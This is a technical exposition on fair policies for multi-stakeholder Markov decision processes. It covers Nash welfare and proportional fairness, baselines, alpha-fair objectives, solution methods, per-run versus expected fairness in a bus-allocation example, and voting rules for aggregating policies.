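Hall and colleagues turn this into a design rule for engineers, in which the choice of welfare function follows from the comparisons the planner can justify. If the planner can tell who is worse off but not by how much, a mild equity requirement leads to max-min. If gains and losses have a common scale but levels do not, the result is a weighted sum. If both levels and differences are comparable, Gini welfare is among the options. If neither is comparable, the remaining option is a product of gains over a baseline.

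The ratio axiom requires a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to someone's rewards changes their ratios, although multiplying by a constant does not. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, study this case, in which each person's utility has its own unit and a fixed zero. They prove that every continuous ranking of positive values that respects Pareto improvements orders them by a product in which each person's value is raised to its own exponent. Anonymity then makes the exponents equal.

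### A convex program that is not linear

The product is not a concave function of the values. If one policy gives two stakeholders (1, 1) and another gives (3, 3), their products are 1 and 9, with an average of 5, but an equal mixture gives (2, 2) and a product of only 4. The logarithm solves this problem. It turns the product into a sum without changing which policy is best, and the program becomes

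```
maximize    Σᵢ log Vᵢ(μ)
subject to  flow equations, μ ≥ 0
```

Each Vᵢ is linear in the occupancies and the logarithm is concave, so the objective is concave and the program is convex. Because the logarithm is strictly concave, all optimal policies give the same values. If two of them gave different values, averaging their occupancies would give a higher objective than either.

Unlike the max-min problem, this one cannot in general be turned into a linear program by adding variables. Take an MDP with one state, three stakeholders and two actions with rewards (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2). If the policy takes the second action with probability x, the product of the stakeholders' expected rewards is (1 − x) · x · (1 + x) = x − x³, which is largest at x = 1/√3, or about 0.577. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has a rational one, but 1/√3 is irrational.

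### No policy gains more in percentages than it loses

Write Vᵢ* for the values at the Nash optimum and Vᵢ for those of any other policy. Mixing a small share ε of the other policy's occupancy measure into the optimal one changes stakeholder i's value to Vᵢ* + ε(Vᵢ − Vᵢ*). At ε = 0, the sum of logarithms changes at the rate

```
Σᵢ (Vᵢ − Vᵢ*) / Vᵢ*
```

and this cannot be positive at an optimum. With n stakeholders, it follows that

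```
Σᵢ Vᵢ / Vᵢ* ≤ n    for every policy
```

In other words, when the planner switches from the Nash policy to any other, the percentage gains never total more than the percentage losses. Network engineers call this condition proportional fairness, and *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) applies it to stakeholder values in MDPs. The condition is also sufficient for optimality. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so if the ratios average at most 1, their product is also at most 1, and no policy has a larger product of values than the Nash policy.

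Values are nonnegative here, so no single ratio in the sum can exceed n. Mandal and Gan conclude that the Nash policy gives everyone at least 1/n of their value under the max-min policy. Their inequality holds for every policy, so it also implies the stronger guarantee that everyone gets at least 1/n of their best possible value.

The factor 1/n cannot be improved, even for the comparison with max-min. Suppose one action gives two stakeholders (0.0001, 1) and the other gives (0.01, 0.01). The max-min policy always takes the second action. The Nash policy takes each action half the time, which gives (0.00505, 0.505). Stakeholder 1 gets about half as much as under max-min, while stakeholder 2 gets about fifty times as much.

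The same inequality gives a guarantee for groups. Suppose k of the n stakeholders could replace the Nash policy with one of their own, but it would run only with probability k/n, and otherwise they would get nothing. This switch cannot make one of them better off without making another of them worse off. Otherwise, each of their ratios Vᵢ/Vᵢ* would be at least n/k, with at least one larger, and the k ratios would sum to more than n, violating the inequality. Economists call the set of outcomes with this property the core.

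*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses this result to write statements on behalf of a group. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The method finds the probability distribution over complete statements with the highest Nash welfare, then recovers a policy from it. To get the probability of a next token, it takes the total probability of the statements that begin with the text so far followed by that token, and divides it by the total probability of all statements that begin with the text so far. The same division recovers any policy from its occupancy measure.

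### Half each for the two districts

In the two-district example, the Nash policy is Pareto optimal, so the crew makes no return moves and the values are (1 − 10m, 18m), where m is the occupancy of moving from A. Setting the derivative of log(1 − 10m) + log(18m) to zero gives

```
10 / (1 − 10m) = 1 / m,    so m = 0.05
```

The Nash solution is the midpoint of the frontier, (0.5, 0.9), where each stakeholder gets half of their best possible value and the crew leaves A with probability 1/11. The values sum to 1.40, compared with 1.29 for max-min. Dividing the frontier inequality 1.8V₁ + V₂ ≤ 1.8 by 0.9 confirms the result, because it gives V₁/0.5 + V₂/0.9 ≤ 2, the optimality condition for two stakeholders.

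The slope of log Vᵢ is 1/Vᵢ, so the implicit weights are 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. Their ratio is 1.8, the same ratio the multipliers produced.

If the planner counts stakeholder 1's rewards in half-units, log V₁ rises by log 2 for every policy, so the crew's policy doesn't change. It also doesn't change if the work in B improves from two units per step to three. The values are then (0.5, 1.35), so stakeholder 2 gets the whole benefit and stakeholder 1 loses nothing, whereas some Gini weights would leave stakeholder 1 with zero after the same improvement. However, Nash welfare gives no extra service to someone who benefits less from each visit. Ju and colleagues describe two jobs that compete for one machine. Proportional fairness gives them equal access whatever their rewards, while max-min gives more access to the job with the lower reward.

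With equal exponents, the result also depends on who counts as one stakeholder. If the residents of B count as two stakeholders with identical rewards, the planner maximizes V₁ · V₂², and the values become (1/3, 1.2). Hall and colleagues therefore allow unequal exponents, which can reflect, for example, ownership shares, priority levels or the number of people a stakeholder represents. Whoever chooses the exponents then decides what share of its best value each side gets.

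### Who sets the baseline

Adding a constant changes the ratios, so the planner has to decide what counts as zero. Suppose stakeholder 1 gets an extra half-unit at every step, whatever the crew does. The planner now maximizes (1.5 − 10m) · 18m, so m rises to 0.075 and the crew's work gives stakeholder 1 only 0.25 instead of 0.5. This makes sense if the rewards measure everything that matters to stakeholder 1, who is now better off and needs less help, but not if the half-unit is only a bookkeeping convention.

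The planner can make the choice of zero explicit by maximizing Σ log(Vᵢ − bᵢ), where the baseline bᵢ is the value that stakeholder i would have without an agreement. The program remains convex because Vᵢ − bᵢ is still linear in the occupancy measure. With a baseline of 0.2 for stakeholder 1 and 0 for stakeholder 2, the product to maximize is (0.8 − 10m) · 18m. The optimum is m = 0.04, with values (0.6, 0.72), and the crew leaves A with probability 1/16.

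A floor of 0.2 would have changed nothing, because the original solution already gave stakeholder 1 more than that. A baseline, however, affects the division even when no stakeholder is close to it. In this example, every 0.1 that stakeholder 1 can add to the baseline gives it another 0.05 and takes 0.09 from stakeholder 2, so both have a reason to argue about where the baseline is set.

Hall and colleagues explain why a baseline is hard to avoid. If neither the levels nor the units of different people's utilities are comparable, the usual independence axiom, together with continuity and a Pareto condition, allows only dictatorship, in which one person's utility alone determines the ranking of outcomes. Nash welfare becomes possible if the ranking of two outcomes may also depend on one fixed baseline outcome. When the planner defines the baseline as an outcome rather than a number, adding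 a constant to a person's rewards doesn't change that person's gain over the baseline.

They suggest baselines that engineers can identify, such as a fallback policy, minimal service or performance during a failure. Their main example is a grid operator that sometimes has to limit the output of customers' solar panels. If the baseline is zero production, the operator needs to know how much each customer values using their own electricity. If the baseline is zero export to the grid, each customer's gain is proportional to the power they export. The factor differs between customers but doesn't affect which policy maximizes Nash welfare, so meter readings are enough.

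The current policy is an obvious baseline but can rule out any change. If the crew never leaves A today, the baseline is (1, 0), and any policy that gives stakeholder 2 something puts stakeholder 1 below the baseline. A worst-case baseline avoids this, but Hall and colleagues point out that the worst attainable outcome is hard to predict when outside conditions keep changing. They want designers to publish the welfare function with its parameters, so that others can at least dispute the baseline.

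### Values at or near zero

If one stakeholder's value is zero, the product is zero no matter what the others get, so (0, 1) and (0, 5) rank equally. This violates the Pareto axiom. Weymark and Tsui prove that once zero values are possible, no continuous ranking can be independent of each stakeholder's units and also count every Pareto improvement as better.

If the planner can randomize, the problem arises only when some stakeholder's value is zero under every policy. If each stakeholder has a positive value under some policy, averaging the occupancy measures of those policies gives everyone a positive value at once. The planner can therefore compute each stakeholder's best value, leave out anyone whose best value is zero, and maximize the product of the remaining stakeholders' values.

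Negative values must be measured from a baseline, because (−3, −3) has a larger product than (−1, −1) even though it is worse for both agents. Ju and colleagues assume that every reward is at least a small positive number, which keeps the logarithms finite. If a planner meets this assumption by adding a small constant to all rewards, they are in effect choosing a slightly negative baseline, so the policy again depends on the units.

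Very small positive values are a harder case. Suppose each step of work in B is worth only 0.001 to stakeholder 2. The Nash policy still leaves A with probability 1/11, which lowers stakeholder 1's value from 1 to 0.5 and gives stakeholder 2 only 0.00045. If the work were worth exactly zero, the planner would exclude stakeholder 2 and the crew would never leave A. Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objects to Nash welfare because a barely perceptible change for someone with very low welfare can outweigh enormous changes for others.

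The objection is convincing if 0.001 measures a tiny benefit on a scale that both stakeholders share. If the number is small only because the unit is large, its size should not affect the choice of policy, and under Nash welfare it does not. The ratio axiom treats the two cases as identical, so a planner who can tell them apart should not accept the axiom.

### The α-fair family

The product belongs to a family of welfare functions with one parameter, α:

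```
F(V) = Σᵢ Vᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α)    for α ≥ 0, α ≠ 1
F(V) = Σᵢ log Vᵢ                   for α = 1
```

At α = 0 this is the plain sum, and as α grows it approaches max-min. Every member is concave in the values and so gives a convex program. Tu and colleagues use an equivalent form that averages the terms and then raises the average to the power 1/(1 − α), so welfare has the same units as the values. For α = 2 this form is the harmonic mean.

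Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, derives the family by placing three requirements on continuous, symmetric measures that rise whenever anyone gains. First, people whom a choice does not affect should have no influence on it, so welfare is a sum of terms g(Vᵢ). Second, multiplying everyone's value by the same number should not change the ranking of choices, so g must be a power or the logarithm. Third, moving value from a better-off person to a worse-off one should never lower welfare if it narrows the gap between them, so g must be concave. Gini welfare does not meet the first requirement, because an unaffected person's value can change the others' ranks and therefore their weights.

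Moulin's second requirement is weaker than Mandal and Gan's ratio axiom, which allows a separate factor for each person. Only α = 1 satisfies the ratio axiom. In the two-district example, measuring stakeholder 1's rewards in half-units at α = 2 raises the weight of "leave at once" in the equivalent lottery from 43% to 51%.

| α | Values (V₁, V₂) | Probability of leaving A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | (0, 1.80) | 1 |
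| 0.5 | (0.36, 1.16) | 0.153 |
| 1 (Nash) | (0.50, 0.90) | 0.091 |
| 2 | (0.57, 0.77) | 0.069 |
| 5 | (0.62, 0.69) | 0.059 |
| ∞ (max-min) | (0.64, 0.64) | 0.053 |

The policy changes gradually with α, whereas under Gini welfare it jumped from one end of the frontier to the equal split. α also determines who benefits when the crew gets better at its work in B. The crew spends more time in B if α is below 1, and stakeholder 1 loses; it keeps the same schedule if α = 1; and it spends less time in B if α is above 1, and both stakeholders gain.

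### Solving the program

A conic solver, which handles linear constraints together with certain standard curved ones, can solve the log program directly. The planner adds one variable tᵢ per stakeholder and writes

```
maximize    Σᵢ tᵢ
subject to  exp(tᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(μ)   for every stakeholder i
            flow equations, μ ≥ 0
```

At the optimum, each tᵢ equals log Vᵢ. The solver approximates the solution to any chosen accuracy in time polynomial in the program's size, but it must hold all the state-action pairs in memory.

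The Frank-Wolfe method needs only software that solves ordinary MDPs. It starts from a policy that gives everyone a positive value and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the current values Vᵢ.
2. Solve the ordinary MDP with the single reward Σ rᵢ/Vᵢ.
3. Mix the occupancy measure of the resulting policy into the current one.

The weight 1/Vᵢ is the derivative of the objective with respect to Vᵢ, so people with lower values get more weight in the next round. For other α-fair objectives, the weight is (1/Vᵢ)^α.

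Suppose the planner starts the two-district example with a lottery that picks "never leave" with probability 0.8 and "leave at once" with probability 0.2. The values are (0.8, 0.36) and the weights are 1.25 and 2.78. "Leave at once" scores 5 and "never leave" scores 1.25, so the method adds the former. If the starting lottery and each added policy get equal shares, the values become (0.4, 1.08). The method then adds "never leave", and the values become (0.6, 0.72). After 99 rounds, the values are (0.498, 0.904).

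Each round also bounds the remaining error. Because the objective is concave, no policy can raise it by more than the best score in step 2 minus n. In the first round this bound is 5 − 2 = 3, which is too large to be useful, but after 99 rounds it is 0.008, so the product is within 1% of the best possible.

A better choice of shares saves most of this work. If the planner picks the best mixture of the starting lottery and "leave at once", the first round gives (0.5, 0.9). In every round, the fully corrective version recomputes the shares of all the policies found so far. In large MDPs, recomputing the shares is a much smaller problem than the full program because it has one unknown per policy instead of one per state-action pair.

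### Convex MDPs

The Frank-Wolfe method also works for many other goals. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies how to minimize a convex function of the occupancy measure, or equivalently maximize a concave one. Constrained MDPs are a special case. In apprenticeship learning, the function is the distance between the system's occupancy measure and an expert's. In pure exploration, the goal is to spread visits as evenly as possible over states and actions.

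Their approach turns each such problem into a game between one player who chooses the policy and another who chooses the rewards. For Nash welfare, the game follows from the identity

```
log V = min over w > 0 of ( w·V − log w − 1 )
```

whose minimum is at w = 1/V. Maximizing Nash welfare therefore means choosing a policy while an opponent chooses one weight per stakeholder to make the total as small as possible. For fixed weights, the policy player faces an ordinary MDP. If the opponent always responds to the average of the past occupancy measures and the policy player then finds the best policy for those weights, the game reproduces the Frank-Wolfe method. If the opponent adjusts the weights in small steps instead, it resembles dual ascent for constrained MDPs.

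Zahavy and colleagues prove that the average occupancy measure approaches the optimum if both players have low regret, meaning that neither does much worse than with the best fixed choice in hindsight. With suitable algorithms, the error after K rounds is at most proportional to 1/√K. The analysis assumes bounded rewards, so for Nash welfare the values must stay away from zero, because the weights 1/Vᵢ grow without limit as Vᵢ approaches zero.

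The rewards generally have to keep changing during training. Every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, but some convex objectives, such as pure exploration, have none, so no fixed reward can have the same set of optimal policies as those objectives. In the two districts, the final Nash weights of 2 and 1.11 give every policy on the frontier the same weighted return, just as the multiplier weights did.

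The guarantees also depend on whether the goal is to minimize or maximize the function. GAIL, a method for imitating an expert, minimizes a convex function of the occupancy measures, so its problem is a convex MDP. DIAYN, which learns a set of clearly different skills, maximizes the same function, which makes its problem nonconvex. The game can still give upper and lower bounds on the optimum of a nonconvex problem, but the two bounds may not be equal.

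## Spare buses for a city and its suburb: fairness on average or in every outcome

Max-min, Gini and Nash welfare have so far combined stakeholder values, which are averages over possible outcomes. A policy can score well on these measures even if every run leaves someone with nothing, because different runs favor different people. Hall and colleagues study this problem in a simulation where a transit operator divides spare buses between a dense city and its suburb.

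The operator has 13 buses. The basic schedule puts six in the city and three in the suburb, which leaves four spares to assign each day. Demand in the suburb is constant, while demand in the city switches at random between moderate and high. Each bus that runs may need maintenance and miss the next day, with a 2% chance in the city and 1% in the suburb. With eight buses in the city and five in the suburb, at least one bus is missing on about one day in five.

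A bus takes 60 minutes to complete its route, so passengers who arrive at random wait 60/(2n) minutes on average when n buses run. The first spare cuts the wait from 5 to 4.3 minutes in the city and from 10 to 7.5 minutes in the suburb. A zone's reward for the day is the waiting time the spares save per traveler, times the number of travelers. Maximizing the total over seven days sends more spares to the city because many more people travel there. Hall and colleagues instead use max-min welfare to protect whichever zone gains less.

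### Four orders of aggregation

Evaluating a week takes three operations: adding up over days, averaging over chance, and combining the zones with the welfare function W. Adding and averaging can trade places without changing the result. A nonlinear W cannot trade places with either of them, which leaves four different criteria. Write rₜ for the list of rewards on day t and E for the average over chance:

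| W applies to | Formula | Abbreviation in Hall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Expected daily rewards | Σₜ W(E[rₜ]) | SCE |
| Actual daily rewards | Σₜ E[W(rₜ)] | SEC |
| Expected totals | W(E[Σₜ rₜ]) | CES |
| Actual totals | E[W(Σₜ rₜ)] | ECS |

If W is a plain sum, all four agree. The max-min, Gini and Nash programs of the earlier cases all use expected totals.

A smaller example shows how far the criteria can differ. Two agents have to handle a task twice. Each time, the controller can give the whole task to one agent, who then bears a cost of 10, or split it, which costs each agent 8. The controller wants the largest cost to be as low as possible. The four criteria give these scores, where lower is better:

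| Plan | Expected daily | Actual daily | Expected totals | Actual totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the task both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Agent 1 first, then agent 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin each time | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Toss one coin for who goes first | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Splitting is best only if each occasion has to be fair by itself. Taking turns is unfair on each occasion but leaves both agents with the same total. The two coin-toss plans differ only in the last column. With a separate toss on each occasion, the same agent gets both tasks half the time and has a total cost of 20, so the largest total averages 15.

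### A typical week and a week of high demand

Hall and colleagues computed a max-min policy for each criterion and simulated 1,000 weeks. They then compared a typical week, in which about a quarter of the days have high city demand, with a week in which every day does.

When the fairness criterion uses actual daily rewards, the operator keeps the two zones' gains close every day. On a high-demand day, each extra city bus saves more waiting time in total, so the city needs fewer of them to match the suburb's gain, and the operator moves spare buses to the suburb. The city therefore loses buses on the days when they would help the most people. Over the week, both zones gain less on average than under any of the other criteria.

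The two criteria based on expectations lead to the opposite schedule, which gives the city more buses on high-demand days and compensates the suburb on moderate days. In a typical week the zones end up nearly equal. The all-high week has no moderate days, so the city's lead grows each day and the week ends with a large gap. The policy doesn't adjust to this gap because it depends only on the day, the current demand and the available buses.

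Under actual totals, the operator also tracks which zone is ahead and sends more buses to the other. This greatly reduces the final gap in both kinds of week. It should also help if the operator has underestimated how often demand is high, because the corrections respond to what has happened so far. With the same underestimate, a policy that equalizes expectations would favor the city in most weeks.

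### Which criteria are convex programs

A problem with a fixed number of days needs a separate occupancy measure for each day. Let μₜ(s, a) be the probability that the system is in state s on day t and the controller takes action a. The flow equations link each day to the one before:

```
Σₐ μₜ(s′, a) = Σ over (s, a) of P(s′ | s, a) μₜ₋₁(s, a)
```

and the starting distribution determines the totals for the first day. In the bus example, the state consists of the city's demand and the number of buses in maintenance. If every available bus runs and each zone always has at least one, there are about 1,100 unknowns for the week.

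When W is applied to actual daily rewards, the objective is the sum of μₜ(s, a) · W(r(s, a)) over all days, states and actions. The planner can compute each W(r(s, a)) in advance, so this is a linear program for any W, even one that is not concave. It is also an ordinary MDP with W(r(s, a)) as its single reward.

The two criteria based on expectations apply W to quantities that are linear in the occupancies, so the program is convex whenever W is concave. It reduces to a linear program for the sum and for max-min, but not for Nash welfare. Standard dynamic programming generally fails for both criteria. Under expected totals, the value of saving another minute in the suburb depends on the savings expected there on all the other days. Under expected daily rewards, the best decision for a high-demand Tuesday depends on what the operator would have done if demand that day had been moderate.

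This scheme does not work for actual totals, because the occupancies do not determine them. In both coin-toss plans, each agent has a 50% chance of getting the task each day, so the occupancies are identical, but the scores are 15 and 10. The numbers μₜ give the probabilities for each day separately, but not how the first day's outcome is related to the second's.

### One occupancy measure, three policies

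The discounted occupancy measure leaves out the same information. In the two-district example, the Nash policy moves the crew out of A with probability 1/11 at each step and has expected values of (0.5, 0.9). Tossing a coin once at the start to decide whether the crew stays in A forever or moves to B forever gives exactly the same occupancy measure. But with the coin toss, one district gets nothing in every run, because the values are either (1, 0) or (0, 1.8).

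A third policy with this occupancy measure keeps the crew in A for six steps with probability 0.41 or seven steps with probability 0.59, then moves it to B permanently. The values are (0.47, 0.96) if the crew stays in A for six steps and (0.52, 0.86) if it stays for seven.

| Policy | Runs in which someone gets nothing | Average of the lowest value | Average geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss at the start | 100% | 0 | 0 |
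| Leave A with probability 1/11 | 9% | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Stay six or seven steps, then leave | 0% | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The three policies have the same occupancies, so any program whose only unknowns are these occupancies treats them as equivalent. Under each policy, the lower of the two expected values is 0.5, and their geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67.

Jensen's inequality explains why the averages over runs never exceed these two numbers. If G is the list of stakeholder returns in one run and W is concave, then

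```
E[ W(G) ] ≤ W( E[G] )
```

with equality for a weighted sum. The more the returns vary between runs, the larger the gap tends to be. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for strongly curved objectives the gap is at least proportional to the variance of the visit frequencies between runs. Their counterexample has the same form as the coin toss, since each run gets stuck in one of two states.

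The product, the geometric mean and the sum of logarithms are rescalings of the same welfare measure. They all lead to the same policy when applied to expected totals, but they can lead to different policies when averaged over runs. Suppose that under one policy the crew leaves A at once in one run out of ten and otherwise stays seven steps. The average geometric mean is 0.60. Under a second policy the crew always stays 22 steps, which gives values of (0.90, 0.18) and a lower geometric mean of 0.40. With logarithms, however, the second policy is better, because the first scores minus infinity when stakeholder 1 sometimes gets nothing. The choice of welfare function therefore also determines how much risk the planner accepts on the stakeholders' behalf.

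### What it costs to keep track

As with limits on the risk of a bad run, the planner can optimize actual totals by adding every stakeholder's accumulated reward to the state. Write z for the list of these running totals and μ_last for the occupancies on the last day. The objective becomes

```
Σ over (s, z, a) of μ_last((s, z), a) · W( z + r(s, a) )
```

which is linear in the new occupancies, again for any W. The difficulty is size. If the planner rounds each zone's running total to 100 levels, there are 10,000 combinations, and the bus program grows from about 1,100 unknowns to as many as 11 million. A third zone's running total would multiply the number by another 100.

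This is still far better than remembering everything. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, store the full history in the state, which works for any function of a run's visit frequencies but makes the number of states grow exponentially with the number of steps. Running totals are enough when welfare depends only on returns. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give an algorithm whose running time is proportional to

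```
|S|² · |A| · (T/α)ᵈ
```

for |S| states, |A| actions, T steps, d stakeholders and rounding to multiples of α. The time is polynomial in the number of steps and exponential in the number of stakeholders.

In their tests, a taxi on a 15 × 15 grid served several queues of passengers for 100 steps. With two queues, the algorithm reached an average geometric mean of 7.6, against 6.4 for the best alternative. With five queues, it reached 2.3 against 1.2. But for max-min welfare with two queues, an alternative that switched between the best policies for each queue scored 4.1 and the algorithm scored 3.0, so the algorithm's policy was not optimal there. The experiments used much coarser rounding than the theoretical guarantee requires.

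Some growth with the number of stakeholders is probably unavoidable. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come arbitrarily close to the best average Nash welfare, even when the MDP is deterministic. Their proof starts from the problem of dividing indivisible goods among people, which is known to be this hard, and turns it into an MDP that presents the goods one at a time. Each action gives the current item to one person, so a good policy gives a good division of the items. The same MDP is easy when welfare is computed from expected totals, because the planner can in effect hand out fractions of an item by lottery.

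Planners can also avoid computing a complete policy in advance. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures from the current situation and chooses only the next action. Another option is to discount old rewards, which *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes so that the memory stays bounded however long the system runs. For example, if each day's weight shrinks by 10% per day, a running total can never exceed ten times the largest daily reward. Whether discounting is fair depends on the case. A suburb may accept that last year's bus schedule no longer counts, but a patient who missed a treatment last year may still be ill because of it.

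### The case for judging every run

Fan and colleagues compute welfare for each run and maximize its average, because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run. In one of their examples, one policy gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. Nash welfare of expected totals ranks the first policy higher, although its Nash welfare is zero in every run.

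Another of their examples shows how much worse a stationary policy can do than one with memory. One of n users, drawn at random, receives a unit of reward. The controller then gives one unit to everybody except a single user. If it remembers who was lucky and leaves that user out, everyone ends with exactly one unit and the geometric mean is 1. A stationary policy leaves out the lucky user only with probability 1/n. Otherwise somebody ends with nothing and the geometric mean is 0, so its average is 1/n. Yet a stationary policy that leaves out a user at random also gives everyone an expected total of exactly one unit, so a planner who looks only at expected totals would see no reason to use memory.

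Memory matters outside MDPs too. *Fair Prophets* (2026) studies a planner who must make irrevocable allocations as people's values become known. If the result must be balanced in every outcome, the right decision also depends on how much of the budget is left when later values appear.

### When averages are enough

Peng and colleagues, who also optimize average welfare over runs, accept that welfare of expected returns makes sense for a decision that the planner faces repeatedly. The two-district example shows how quickly repetition helps. Suppose the crew tosses a new coin in each of K separate runs with the same two stakeholders, and each stakeholder's value is averaged over the runs. The expected product of the two averages is

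```
0.45 · (1 − 1/K)
```

which is 0 for one run, 0.225 for two and 0.405 for ten. The limit of 0.45 is the Nash optimum.

Gao, Iravani and Sinclair (2026), in *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations*, reach a similar conclusion for a truck that carries a fixed supply to several sites and learns each site's demand only on arrival. After simulating different objectives, they recommend balancing the outcome of the single trip for disaster relief and averages for weekly food-bank deliveries. A site that gets too little food one week can get more the next, but a later delivery would come too late for a village left without water after an earthquake.

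One very long run can replace many runs only under certain conditions. Mutti and colleagues suggested that the difference between expected and actual frequencies fades when the process never ends. Santos and colleagues show that this holds for long-run averages if the process settles into a single group of recurring states under every deterministic stationary policy. It does not hold in general with discounting, because the first steps keep a fixed share of the total weight however long the run lasts. It also does not hold for a crew that can get stuck in one district.

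Repetition also helps only if the same people take part in each run. As with Arizona's roads, repetition does not average out an error in the probabilities or a shock that affects every run.

The other defense of averages is that stakeholders may prefer a lottery. If two agents face the task from Hall and colleagues only once, a coin toss gives each an expected cost of 5, while splitting the task gives each a certain cost of 8. Agents who care only about expected cost would both choose the coin toss. A planner who minimizes the largest actual cost would still split the task, because 8 is less than the 10 that the loser of the toss would bear, and this makes both agents worse off by their own standards. The argument is weaker if a cost of 10 is more than twice as bad as a cost of 5, since expected cost then no longer describes what the agents want.

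Average welfare over runs does not guarantee a fair result in every run either. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) makes this point about placing facilities, where the expected cost of the worst-off person is still an average. Suppose that under one policy the lowest value is 0.6 in nine runs out of ten and zero in the tenth. Its average is 0.54, which is higher than that of a policy that guarantees 0.5 every time. Totals at the end of a run also don't show the order of events. A suburb could go without spare buses from Monday to Thursday and catch up by Sunday. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *Remembering to Be Fair* that planners often need to assess fairness during a run, for example at regular intervals.

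Before using a larger state, a planner can check whether it could raise welfare much. The program for expected totals gives a policy and an optimal welfare level, and by Jensen's inequality no policy can have a higher average welfare over runs than that level. The planner can simulate the policy many times, compute W for each run and compare the average with this limit. In the two-district example, the 1/11 rule averages 0.49 against a limit of 0.67, so a policy with memory is worth looking for. Staying six or seven steps comes within 1% of the limit, and the crew only has to count its steps.

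## Policy aggregation: voting when utilities cannot be compared

The programs so far take each stakeholder's rewards as given. Alamdari and colleagues consider a planner who has to infer the rewards by watching what people do. Multiplying a person's rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change how that person ranks policies or behaves. The planner therefore cannot tell from behavior which of these reward functions is right, and a rule whose answer differs between them depends on an arbitrary choice.

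Adding a constant to one stakeholder's values does not change which policy maximizes the sum, because every policy's total shifts by the same amount, but rescaling those values can. Either change can alter the policy chosen under max-min or Gini welfare. Under Nash welfare, rescaling has no effect on the choice, but adding a constant can change it. Setting zero at each stakeholder's worst achievable value removes the dependence on added constants, but the choice then depends on how bad the worst policy is for each stakeholder.

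Alamdari and colleagues assume that the inference is otherwise correct. This is a demanding assumption because a person's favorite policy does not reveal how they rank all the others.

### Ranking a policy by volume

Voting rules need only rankings, but an MDP has far too many deterministic policies to list. Alamdari and colleagues measure volumes in the occupancy polytope instead. For stakeholder i, a policy with value v has the rank

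```
Fᵢ(v) = volume of { μ : Vᵢ(μ) ≤ v } / volume of the whole polytope
```

which is the probability that a policy drawn uniformly from the polytope is no better for that stakeholder. Changing the scale or adding a constant does not affect it.

In the two-district example the polytope is a triangle, and its corners have the values (1, 0), (0, 1.8) and (0, 0). The policies that stakeholder 1 likes better than a given one form a smaller triangle with sides 1 − V₁ times as long. The ranks are therefore

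```
F₁ = 1 − (1 − V₁)²
F₂ = 1 − (1 − V₂/1.8)²
```

A policy that gives a stakeholder half of their best possible value beats 75% of all policies, because many policies waste time on travel.

### Four voting rules

The proportional veto core lets every group of stakeholders veto a share of the volume proportional to the group's size, so 40% of the stakeholders can veto 40% of the volume. A group blocks a policy if all its members prefer every policy in some set that is too large for the others to veto. In the two districts, each stakeholder can veto half of the triangle, and the core is the part of the frontier between (0.29, 1.27) and (0.71, 0.53). The algorithm finds a policy in the core by having the n stakeholders take turns cutting away the part they like least, each removing about 1/n of the original volume. The order matters here because if stakeholder 1 cuts first, the result is close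 to (0.29, 1.27), the end of the core that is better for stakeholder 2.

Quantile fairness maximizes the lowest rank that any stakeholder gives the policy. The two districts get (0.5, 0.9), the same values as under Nash welfare, and both stakeholders rank the policy above 75% of the others. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, however many stakeholders there are, some policy ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of the polytope's volume for all of them. The polytope's center of mass is such a policy, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

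Their example showing that 1/e cannot be improved needs a correction. It has one state and as many agents as actions, and each agent is rewarded for one particular action. When there are many actions, the policy that takes them all equally often ranks above 1 − 1/e of the volume, or 63%. The bound is exact if we reverse the rewards, so that each agent dislikes one action.

Under approval voting, each stakeholder approves the policies whose rank is at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. Both stakeholders in the example approve (0.5, 0.9) for any α up to 0.75. Above that level, no policy gets two approvals, so the rule has to favor one district. Plurality is the case α = 1, in which stakeholders approve only policies that give them their best possible value.

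Borda count maximizes the sum of the ranks. On the two-district frontier, this sum equals 1 + 2V₁V₂/1.8, so Borda count also chooses the Nash policy.

### What the computation costs

| Rule | Difficulty once the ranks are known | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Veto core | polynomial time | successive cuts |
| Quantile fairness | polynomial time | one linear program per trial level |
| Approval, α up to 1/e | polynomial time | same as quantile fairness |
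| Approval, α above 7/8 | NP-hard | mixed-integer program |
| Plurality | NP-hard even to approximate well | mixed-integer program |
| Borda count | unknown | convex program in a special case, otherwise mixed-integer |

For quantile fairness, the planner tries a level q, looks up the value each stakeholder needs to reach it, and solves a constrained MDP with those values as lower bounds. A binary search then finds the highest feasible q.

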